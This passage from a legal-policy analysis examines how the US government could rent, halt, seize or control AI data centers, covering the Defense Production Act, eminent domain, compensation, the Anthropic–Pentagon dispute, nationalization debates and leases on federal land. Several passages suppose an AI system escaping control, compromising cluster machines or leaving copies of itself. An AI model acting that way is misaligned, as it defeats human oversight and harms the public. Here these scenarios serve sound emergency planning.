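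The operator of a cluster with many customers would have some choice about whom to displace, and a bad choice could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Dodge quotes a government warning that a priority order for chips could divert them from a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. An agency could reduce this risk by asking the operator, before the order takes effect, which customers it plans to displace.

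The Army would buy 144 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-equivalent hour, that would cost $288 million, which the Army would probably pay from its own budget. Dunmore is not allowed to charge the Army more than it charges comparable customers.

For that money the Army gets computing time and the services Dunmore normally includes, such as power, cooling and repairs. It doesn't get the chips, the building or Larch's weights, and it has no claim on Larch's engineers. It has to bring its own models and people who can run them, and any classified work would take place in a building full of staff without security clearances. After 60 days the chips go back to Larch.

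The government could buy its own chips under Title III. Dodge proposes doing this to build a public cloud, using Title I to move the government up the chipmakers' waiting list and the Defense Production Act Fund to pay. The fund can carry over at most $750 million in unspent money each year. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so $750 million would buy about 25 megawatts' worth, compared with 824 megawatts at Abilene. In an emergency, a rated order for existing capacity would be faster and would provide much more computing capacity.

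### Could the Act be used to stop a cluster?

The Army's order halved the speed of Larch's run as a side effect. An official who wanted to stop the run might therefore try to order all of Dunmore's capacity and fill it with government work, or allocate the chips to someone else. It is unsettled whether the Act, which is meant for obtaining production, can be used to prevent it.

The broad reading rests on the statute's text, which lets the president allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense requires. Under the regulation, officials can issue a directive ordering a company to stop producing something. In 1942 the War Production Board used an earlier statute with nearly the same wording to close the country's gold mines, hoping that the miners would go to work in copper mines. In October 1950, weeks after the DPA became law, officials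 used it to ban new construction of places of amusement. If protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, the government could argue that halting a model able to attack that infrastructure does too.

On the narrow reading, those shutdowns were lawful because they freed labor or materials that the war effort needed. Stopping a training run and leaving the chips idle would free capacity that nobody is going to use. The regulation forbids rated orders for more than the buyer needs, which seems to rule out renting a cluster to keep it empty. It also requires the Commerce Department to spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers, so a directive aimed at one company would be hard to defend. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling gives challengers another argument against reading general words to grant a sweeping power.

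A court would probably lean toward the narrow reading. It would want to know what the government planned to run on the chips. The court would probably uphold the order if the chips were needed for urgent military work, even if officials were also glad to see the training run stop. But if the government had no work for the chips, its scarcity findings would look like a pretext.

But Dunmore would probably obey before any court ruled, since Section 707 protects it from liability for complying even if the order is later held invalid. Any lawsuit would come from Larch, which could ask for a restraining order within days.

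Filling a cluster with government work is also a poor way to halt a model. Larch could continue the run on another operator's chips. At the same assumed price, renting all of Abilene for 60 days would cost about $2.9 billion. If the emergency is a loss of control, the government would also be moving its own work onto machines that the AI system may have compromised. Allocating new chips away from a developer avoids some of these problems, but it affects only the next cluster. It could slow the growth of training over months or years, but it would not stop a run already under way.

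### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Act was over Anthropic's contract terms, not chips. The Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contract. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to agree.

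Rozenshtein thought the most likely demand was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, since Claude's weights wouldn't change. It could also argue that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold Claude without its usage policy, so the Pentagon was demanding a product Anthropic doesn't supply. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein judged that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

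Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly in the Act. The government could respond that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the retraining demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute than the DPA, but Anthropic could also have argued that compelled retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

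Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth, who had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, then used procurement law to exclude it. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The exclusion was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because a DPA order would have rested on Claude being essential to national defense, while the exclusion rested on Claude being a danger to national defense.

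The courts have split over the exclusion, which Hegseth based on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

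For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. Neither lawsuit tested what the government can do to an AI company under the DPA.

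An order for computing capacity would raise fewer of these problems. An hour on a rented chip is a standard product with a market price, so Oracle would struggle to argue that the Army was asking for something new. The Act is much better suited to obtaining hardware than to changing a model or the terms on which its developer offers it.

### Expiry and the bill to narrow Title I

Most of the DPA is due to lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It had been set to expire on September 30, but Section 2004 of the stopgap funding bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date. The House cleared the bill by 370 votes to 48, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the programs it extended. Trump signed it on September 2. In October, the government put DPA money toward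 a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses of the Act in the past 40 years, in October and November 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991. The earlier one covered all of the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that kept priority orders for the armed forces going under other laws. Those laws refer to articles and materials, so it is unclear whether they would cover rented computing. They also wouldn't help the Department of Homeland Security in a civilian emergency.

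Parts of the Act would survive a lapse. Section 707 has no expiry date, so a company that had obeyed an earlier order would keep its protection. The power to demand information would continue for two years afterward. An agency that expects to need computing capacity shortly after December 11 should still try to place its order before then.

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, and limit when a president can use Title I. Currently, the president only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, the order would have to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster-relief law), or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

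In an AI emergency such as a large cyberattack, the change would add perhaps an hour, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature. It would have been a bigger obstacle in February, when Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency that Claude's contract terms were making worse. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

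## Taking possession or ownership of a cluster on private land

A rated order gets the government time on chips that someone else owns and runs. To take the site itself, officials need a law that authorizes it. President Harry Truman tried to take private property without such a law in 1952.

### Truman and the steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, so little changed inside the mills. The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power at the time, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman relied instead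 on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, according to the opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on FindLaw. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that taking private property to keep production going was a job for Congress, not for the military.

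The government had held the steel mills for almost eight weeks when the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in *Youngstown* (1952). A president who sent marshals into Stargate Abilene without statutory authority might also hold it for a while, perhaps long enough for the emergency to pass. But the owners could cite *Youngstown* immediately, and a judge might end the seizure within days.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

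- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has little chance.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts will rarely uphold it.

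Justice Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in his last group, presidential acts that conflict with the will of Congress. Congress had already passed laws for seizing plants that refused defense orders, condemning facilities, and handling strikes without seizure, and Truman had used none of them.

If a president seized a cluster without a statute, the government would argue that the seizure fell in the zone of twilight, because Congress has never legislated on taking over an AI system. The owner would answer that Congress has legislated on taking land and factories, and that it let the Defense Production Act's requisition power end in 1953. The owner probably has the better argument if the government wants to use the chips, but the case is closer if an AI system has escaped control. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency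 if Congress had set no procedure for it, and no current statute sets one for an escaped AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would set one. If it passed, a president who seized a site without following that procedure would be in a weaker legal position than today.

Jackson also explained why President Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in June 1941 was no precedent for Truman's. The plant's owners had told the government that the situation was beyond their control, and they came close to consenting. A developer or operator that had lost control of an AI system might do the same. If Crusoe and Oracle agree to let the marshals in, the government doesn't need a seizure power, so officials should ask the companies for a written answer before looking for one.

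### Federal eminent domain, step by step

If the owner refuses, the ordinary lawful way to take a site is eminent domain. Two sections of federal law, 40 U.S.C. 3113 and 3114, set out the procedure, and U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023) gives their text. An agency would go through these steps:

1. *Authority.* The official must already have permission from Congress to acquire real estate for a public use. The condemnation sections don't supply it. The armed forces have standing authority to condemn land for purposes such as fortifications and training camps, but a data center is an awkward fit.
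2. *Funds.* The agency needs money that Congress has appropriated, and its head must expect the final price to stay within any limit Congress has set. Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorize one.
3. *Declaration of taking.* The agency applies to the attorney general, who has 30 days to start a case in federal court but can do it the same afternoon. With the petition, the government can file a signed declaration that states its authority and the public use, describes the land, includes a plan, and estimates the compensation. It must also state what interest the government is taking, which can be less than full ownership.
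4. *Deposit.* The government pays the estimated compensation into the court.
5. *Title.* Ownership passes as soon as the government has filed the declaration and paid the deposit. An appeal doesn't delay it.
6. *Possession.* The judge decides when the occupants have to leave and on what terms, and can make orders about mortgages, rents, taxes and insurance.

The court sets the final price later. If it exceeds the deposit, the government owes the difference with interest.

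An agency that already has the authority and money could therefore own the land under a cluster within a day, but one without them would first need an act of Congress. To prepare the declaration, the agency also has to know who owns what. At Abilene, the declaration would have to deal with Lancium's land, the joint venture's buildings and JPMorgan Chase's loan, so an agency that hadn't searched the title beforehand would lose time.

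Courts have sometimes given the government possession long before title. In *United States v. Dow*, a wartime judge gave the government "immediate possession" of a strip of land for a pipeline. It entered within ten days and finished the pipeline in 1943, but didn't file a declaration of taking until 1946. Part of its authority came from a 1942 war powers act that has since expired. The Supreme Court held that the taking happened on entry, so the compensation belonged to whoever owned the land then. The date of taking would matter even more for chips, because they lose value quickly.

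Most recent news about eminent domain and data centers is about power companies taking strips of other people's land for the transmission lines that data centers need. *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (Walayat, 2026) explains that states delegate the power to utilities, and that landowners can object that a line serving a private data center isn't a "public use". The Supreme Court reads that phrase broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it let a Connecticut city take homes for private development, and 45 states then changed their laws. Neither the objection nor those laws would help the owner of a cluster much against a federal taking, because state laws don't bind the federal government and a site that federal officials themselves occupy for an emergency is more clearly a public use than a private development is.

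### Land, chips, weights and people

The federal procedure covers "real estate" and "land", which includes the buildings and probably the substations and cooling plant fixed to them. The racks at Abilene belong to Oracle, which doesn't own the buildings, and a crew can unplug a rack and truck it away. The government could argue that racks plumbed into a building's cooling system are part of the building, but a court would more likely treat them as Oracle's movable property. Oracle could then ask the judge for time to remove them, which would leave the government with eight empty buildings and a very large electricity connection.

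That might be enough for a halt, but it would be useless to an army that wanted the chips. Training at the site would stop, and Oracle would need months to find another place with 800 megawatts to spare.

The Defense Production Act's old requisition power also covered equipment, but nothing as broad has replaced it. The Constitution doesn't limit eminent domain to land, so Congress could pass a new law, but the government would have to pay for whatever it took. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that the duty to pay applies to movable goods. It had held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, and that ruling probably covers unpublished model weights.

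Even under such a law, weights would be an unusual kind of property to take because they can be copied. A developer made to hand over one copy would still have its own and would lose little, as long as the government guarded its copy well. If the government demanded every copy, it would be taking the developer's main asset and would owe compensation to match its value.

No law could force the staff to keep working, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. When Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer seized the steel mills in 1952, he avoided this problem by leaving the companies' managers in place. The same approach would probably work for technicians who maintain pumps and replace failed chips, because their jobs would hardly change, but the researchers who understand the model could resign.

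### Plants that refuse defense orders

Congress has kept two laws that let the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a defense order. They are separate from the Defense Production Act and wouldn't lapse with it.

Under the older law, 50 U.S.C. 3816 (*Utilization of industry*), the president first orders "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it on time. If it refuses or fails, the president can take "immediate possession" of the plant and have an agency operate it. Anyone who willfully refuses faces up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

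This law was written for goods such as steel and shells, and it is hard to apply to a cluster. An hour of computing is a service, so the government's lawyers would have to identify something in the order that counts as an article, perhaps a finished file of model weights. Dunmore, the operator in the earlier examples, could answer that it rents out machines and has never made a model for anyone. It could also keep its plant by accepting the order.

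For any order above $25 million, the president must also notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses and then wait for 60 days of continuous session. Recesses of more than three days don't count, so the wait could last several months. At $2 per chip per hour, $25 million would rent 500,000 chips for 25 hours. An agency might try to split a large order into smaller ones, but a judge would probably recognize that as an attempt to avoid the requirement.

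The second law, 10 U.S.C. 4882, applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It has no dollar limit or waiting period, and any department can use it. According to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, it covers plants that make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily switch to making them. In a war, a court might accept that computing is a necessary supply, although the section was plainly written for factories.

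Both laws let the government run a plant to produce something, but neither gives it grounds to take a cluster and leave it switched off.

Officials would also have to decide when a seizure ends. In *Executive Order 9473*, Roosevelt (1944) told the secretary of war to give up the International Nickel Company's plants within 60 days of restoring their earlier efficiency. That test suits a plant the government seized to keep it working, but an order issued after a loss of control over an AI system would need a different one, such as a finding by outside experts that no copy of the system remains on the site's machines.

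### What the government would have to pay

Three Supreme Court cases from the 1940s and early 1950s show how the bill depends on what the government does with the property.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the government had taken part of a Chicago warehouse for about a year from General Motors, a tenant with several years left on its lease, and wanted to pay a share of the long-term rent. The Court held that the government owed what a short-term occupant would have paid on the open market, and that this price could reflect the tenant's cost of clearing out and moving its goods. General Motors couldn't claim for lost business. Under the same principle, the government would owe more rent for a short seizure of a cluster, because moving a training run out and back is expensive. The developer couldn't claim for losses from releasing its model late.

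*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) arose from Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. The owners kept running their mines, and the government argued that it had not really taken them. The Court disagreed and made the government cover Pewee's loss from a wage increase ordered during the seizure. So if the government takes formal possession of a data center but leaves the operator's staff to run it, it still owes compensation, which may include losses caused by its instructions.

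In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for destroying property to keep it from the enemy. Army engineers had destroyed oil terminals in Manila in December 1941 as Japanese troops approached, and the Army paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed but not for the terminals. The government could rely on *Caltex* if a commander destroyed a cluster in the path of an invasion. If officials destroyed one in Ohio to stop a runaway AI system, the government would have to argue that the ruling covers more than keeping property from an enemy, perhaps by citing the old rule that a city needn't pay for a house it pulls down to stop a fire.

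The government may owe no compensation if it halts a cluster without occupying it. The War Production Board closed gold mines in 1942, and their owners sued for compensation. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1958, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A long halt could still give a cluster's owner a claim, but it would be much harder to win than a claim over a seized building.

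If the seizure is unlawful, the owner may have trouble recovering any money. The justices noted this doubt in *Youngstown* when the government argued that the steel companies could sue for damages later. That uncertainty gives judges a reason to stop an unlawful seizure at once.

### Illustration: renting or buying 500,000 chips

Suppose the government occupies a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and that each would rent for $2 an hour. The rental value would be $24 million a day, so sixty days would cost $1.44 billion and a year about $8.8 billion. If the government paid for electricity and repairs itself, it would owe the owners less rent but wouldn't save much overall.

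To buy the site, the government would have to pay its market value, which can be roughly estimated from the cost of building it. With the same power use per H100-equivalent as Abilene, a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 400 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, it would cost nearly $18 billion, including about $12 billion for computing hardware. The federal eminent domain procedure might apply only to the rest of the site, which accounts for about $6 billion.

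On these figures, renting costs less than buying for about two years. A temporary seizure therefore suits an emergency that lasts weeks. A government that expects to need the chips for more than two years would do better to buy them, although by then they would be well behind the newest. The purchase price would be lower if the chips were older and higher if there were a shortage.

Future sites will be more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need a 5-gigawatt data center and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, a site that size would cost $220 billion.

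The owners would then have to divide the money. OpenAI's share at Abilene would be uncertain. It might be owed something, as General Motors was, if its contract counts as a lease of particular machines. If it has only bought a service, the government would probably owe it nothing, as in the 1918 steel case.

### Control without a takeover

A government can gain considerable control over a developer while the company stays privately owned. Researchers call this "soft nationalization", as opposed to hard nationalization, in which the state takes over the company.

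The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States would proceed in stages. Officials would first gather information through reports on training runs, tests of models and disclosure of large clusters. They would then set conditions, such as limits on who may use a model or where its weights may go. Next they would bring the developer into government work through classified projects, secure facilities and priority access to power and chips. They would take over the developer only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The result would resemble the defense industry, which is privately owned but depends on the government and answers to it in a war.

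Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's approval before widely releasing their latest models, after negotiating with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

Equity stakes have received more attention. On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials for months. It also cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds interests in about 20 companies. Some are "golden shares", which usually carry a veto over certain company decisions. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that in many of these deals the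 government received shares in return for federal money that was originally meant to come without that condition.

The US government got its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel under a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. No similar subsidy fund exists for AI developers, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) concludes that a stake in one would probably require an act of Congress.

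Buying a stake would also be a poor way to respond to an emergency. In July the talks concerned stakes of 5 percent, and SiliconANGLE (2026) valued 5 percent of OpenAI at $42.6 billion. That is more than twice the cost of the whole cluster in the illustration, and a 5 percent shareholder can't order anyone to stop a training run. A golden share could carry a right to halt training if the government asked for one. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund, with voting rights and seats on the board. The fund could then press for a halt from inside the company, though acting through a board would be slow in an emergency.

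Contracts are cheaper and can be more exact. An agency that buys a developer's services could require it to maintain a tested shutdown procedure, reserve a share of its chips for emergencies, and keep staff with security clearances on call. The government could write similar terms into its contracts with Oracle or Amazon, which control the hardware. But a company can turn down a contract. In February, Anthropic showed that at least one developer would give up a Pentagon contract over terms it objected to.

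### The dispute over state ownership

Nationalization used to be a fringe idea in the United States, but people in the industry now take it seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling other executives that "we're going to be nationalized."

The best argument for state ownership in an emergency is that government orders depend on the cooperation of a company that has a great deal to lose by obeying them. Each order needs a legal basis and a named recipient, and the company knows more than officials about where copies of its models are. As owner, the state could pause training, withdraw a model and search every server without negotiating each step. It could also continue after the first week, when the company would otherwise be challenging the orders in court.

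*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the bluntest case for public seizure. Ackerman regards frontier AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few "oligarchs" and thinks the public has to take it from them as a matter of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A government would probably not leave any other private business to its owners if their own staff gave such odds. Ackerman's remedy is weaker than his argument. He wants to use the Defense Production Act to take frontier AI without paying its owners, which neither the Act nor the Fifth Amendment allows.

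Other supporters have milder plans. Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly with the companies at a few heavily secured sites, beginning with a pilot project. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) would wait for the companies to fail financially, then turn the research staff into something like a national laboratory and run the data centers like public water or power utilities. They are planning for a market crash rather than an AI emergency, but a government that took over a developer for any reason would need a similar plan for the following month. Buying a bankrupt company would also avoid most of the legal trouble described above.

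Opponents worry most about concentrated power. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both equity stakes and outright ownership because officials would then choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead. David Sacks fears that nationalization would push companies and government to merge faster and lead to something like China's social credit system. The February dispute gives this worry some support, because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance of Americans, and no company could have refused if the government had owned Claude. Supporters can correctly reply that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, although elections are years apart.

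The next objection is that the staff would leave. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, the pseudonymous jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a developer's success depends largely on unwritten knowledge shared among a small number of researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at will. In his scenario, the government compels a developer to retrain its model. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four essential people resign within a month, investors and customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

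His scenario is invented, and it assumes that the government wants to stay at the frontier. A government that wants a halt loses nothing if the company slows down. The objection is much stronger when the government wants to use the models, or needs the researchers' help to contain a system only they understand. It also suggests that taking over a single developer would achieve little, because its best people could soon be training the next model for a competitor.

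The most practical objection to a direct takeover is delay. The Cairo Review article lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional questions that would take time to settle. A president could occupy a building in the meantime, but the emergency would probably be over before anyone knew who owned the company. Congress could shorten the delay by passing a law in advance. The article cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability, and presents it as an early sign of contingency planning.

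Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a Georgetown research center on technology and security, would not give either side full control. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she called for a government agency with enough technical skill to examine what companies are building and how they test it. Such an agency would be useful under any of these plans, because a government that seized a cluster would need people who could tell what was running on it.

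## Clusters on federal land

Since 2025, federal agencies have been offering federal land on military bases and at old nuclear plants to companies that build AI data centers. The company would rent the land for decades, pay for the buildings and own them. The government would be the landlord, and its rights would depend on the lease and the statute behind it. It has more control at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, where it owns the supercomputers and can reassign them by instructing the contractor that runs the laboratory.

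### The two siting orders

President Biden began the program with Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to choose at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers, which he wanted running by the end of 2027. Developers would have to pay all the costs, bring enough new clean power to cover their use, meet security standards, and cooperate with government evaluations of the national-security risks of models on the sites. The order would have given officials an established way to ask what a tenant was running in an emergency.

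President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which dropped the clean-power condition and the model evaluations. The new order directs the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find sites, speed up environmental reviews and lease the land competitively, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand and costs at least $500 million. The order is meant to get data centers built quickly, so an agency that wants the right to halt or use one has to negotiate that right with the tenant.

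### What companies plan to build, and where

At least five federal sites had a named developer by early December 2026. None of the five is known to be running AI chips yet.

| Site | Landlord | Developer | Planned size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 GW | Groundbreaking in March 2026; lease unsigned in late August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced in July 2026; lease unsigned in late August; completion due in 2031 |
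| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Chosen in March 2026 for exclusive talks; first operation due in fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Chosen in March 2026 for exclusive talks; first operation due in fiscal 2029 |

The announcements can make these projects sound further along than they are. Two cabinet secretaries attended the groundbreaking at Portsmouth, but the Energy Department was still working on the leases there and at Paducah five months later (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, cautions that Amentum's selection is not a final lease award. The U.S. Army gives the same warning about Carlyle and CyrusOne in *Army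 reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

Portsmouth would draw at least five times as much power as Colossus 2 does today. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) describes the campus as "on and around" the former uranium plant, so the department may not be the landlord for all of it.

The Energy Department originally chose four sites from a list of 16: Paducah, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. It has turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge but hasn't ruled out a data center there. It asked for proposals for Idaho in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

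The armed forces have offered much more land than they have found tenants for. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee, and in April 2026 it added 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska. Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases* reports that the leases at the first five can run for 50 years, or longer if that would promote national defense. The Army also offered 50-year terms in the round in which it chose Carlyle and CyrusOne. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the Army invited proposals for nine bases, with terms of 25 years and a possible extension. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg had been offered in the earlier round, and the other seven were new. Companies have until January 18, 2027, to respond.

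### The military leasing law

The Army and Air Force lease land under section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Leases*. It allows the secretary of a military department to rent out property that the department controls and doesn't currently need, on any terms the secretary thinks "will promote the national defense" or be "in the public interest".

That wording could support a clause that lets an official halt a tenant's computing. Truman lost the steel case because Congress had given him no power to take the mills, but here Congress has let the secretary choose the terms, and the tenant would have agreed to them.

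A lease must normally last no more than five years and let the secretary revoke it "at any time". The secretary can waive either or both of these rules after deciding that doing so would promote national defense or the public interest. Every lease on offer here needs a waiver of the five-year limit, and the largest will probably also get at least a partial waiver of the revocation rule. A gigawatt cluster costs about $44 billion, and few banks would lend that much to a tenant whom the Army could evict without a reason.

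A long lease can still be revocable when less money is at stake. The Army's lease for a solar array at Fort Carson, Colorado, published by the Department of Energy (2013), runs for 20 years from November 2007 but is "revocable as hereinafter provided". It also restricts the land to solar power unless the secretary approves another use in writing. A similar clause in a data center lease could require the tenant to get approval before changing the site's use, though a permitted use of "commercial data center" would cover almost any training run.

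Another provision prevents a lease from committing the Army to annual payments above $500,000, whether for renting the property back or for anything else. At $2 per chip per hour, that would buy about 15 minutes of Stargate Abilene's full computing capacity. The Army could still sign a separate contract for computing or place a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

The Army could also take computing power as rent. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, but it can pay in kind, including with services related to activities on the land. CoStar reports that the Army prefers payment in kind, possibly including access to computing power, while the Air Force wants cash. If the Army's lease reserved a share of the chips, the Army would have that capacity from the first day of an emergency without displacing other users.

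### The Energy Department's leases

The Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act let the Energy Department sell or lease land it acquired for nuclear work, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). The department must first consider whether it needs the land for its own missions, how contaminated the land is, and what nearby communities and tribes want.

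Neither law has a revocation rule like the military one, so the department's right to end a lease depends on the terms Brookfield or SB Energy will accept. The department can most easily add emergency terms before it signs.

The Department of Energy will at least have contractors working around the Paducah data center for decades, because it expects the site's cleanup to last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). But the department won't control the site's electricity supply. Its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names NextEra as the owner of the power plant, Big Rivers as the wholesale supplier and a local cooperative as the retail supplier. To cut the power, the department would have to deal with those companies much as it would at a private site.

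### Does federal land mean federal control?

The Army would need the same authority to seize chips and model weights on its own land as on private land, and would owe the same compensation, because they would still be private property. The five named developers are two investment firms, a data center builder, an engineering contractor and SoftBank's energy company, and none of them trains frontier models. They will probably rent the buildings to a company like Oracle, which would own the chips and rent them to an AI developer. The Army's lease with Carlyle wouldn't bind the chip owner or the AI developer unless it required Carlyle to pass its terms on to them.

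Revoking the lease wouldn't give the government the chips either. The Army requires its tenants to decommission their data centers and restore the land, so a tenant that loses its lease is supposed to remove its equipment. Army leases commonly let the government keep or remove whatever a tenant leaves behind, and let the Army set the removal deadline after a revocation. If the Army set a two-day deadline and then kept the racks, a court would probably treat that as a taking and make the government pay for them.

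Lenders would also slow an attempt to end a lease. The Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026) mentions termination rights for the government, national-security provisions and protections for lenders. Such protections usually require the landlord to warn the lender before ending the lease and give it time to fix the problem or find a new tenant, which can take months.

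If the government breaks a lease on federal land, the tenant's usual remedy is to claim money in the Court of Federal Claims, which doesn't normally order the government to give a site back. A lockout on a base could therefore be harder to undo than the seizure of a private building, although the government could owe just as much.

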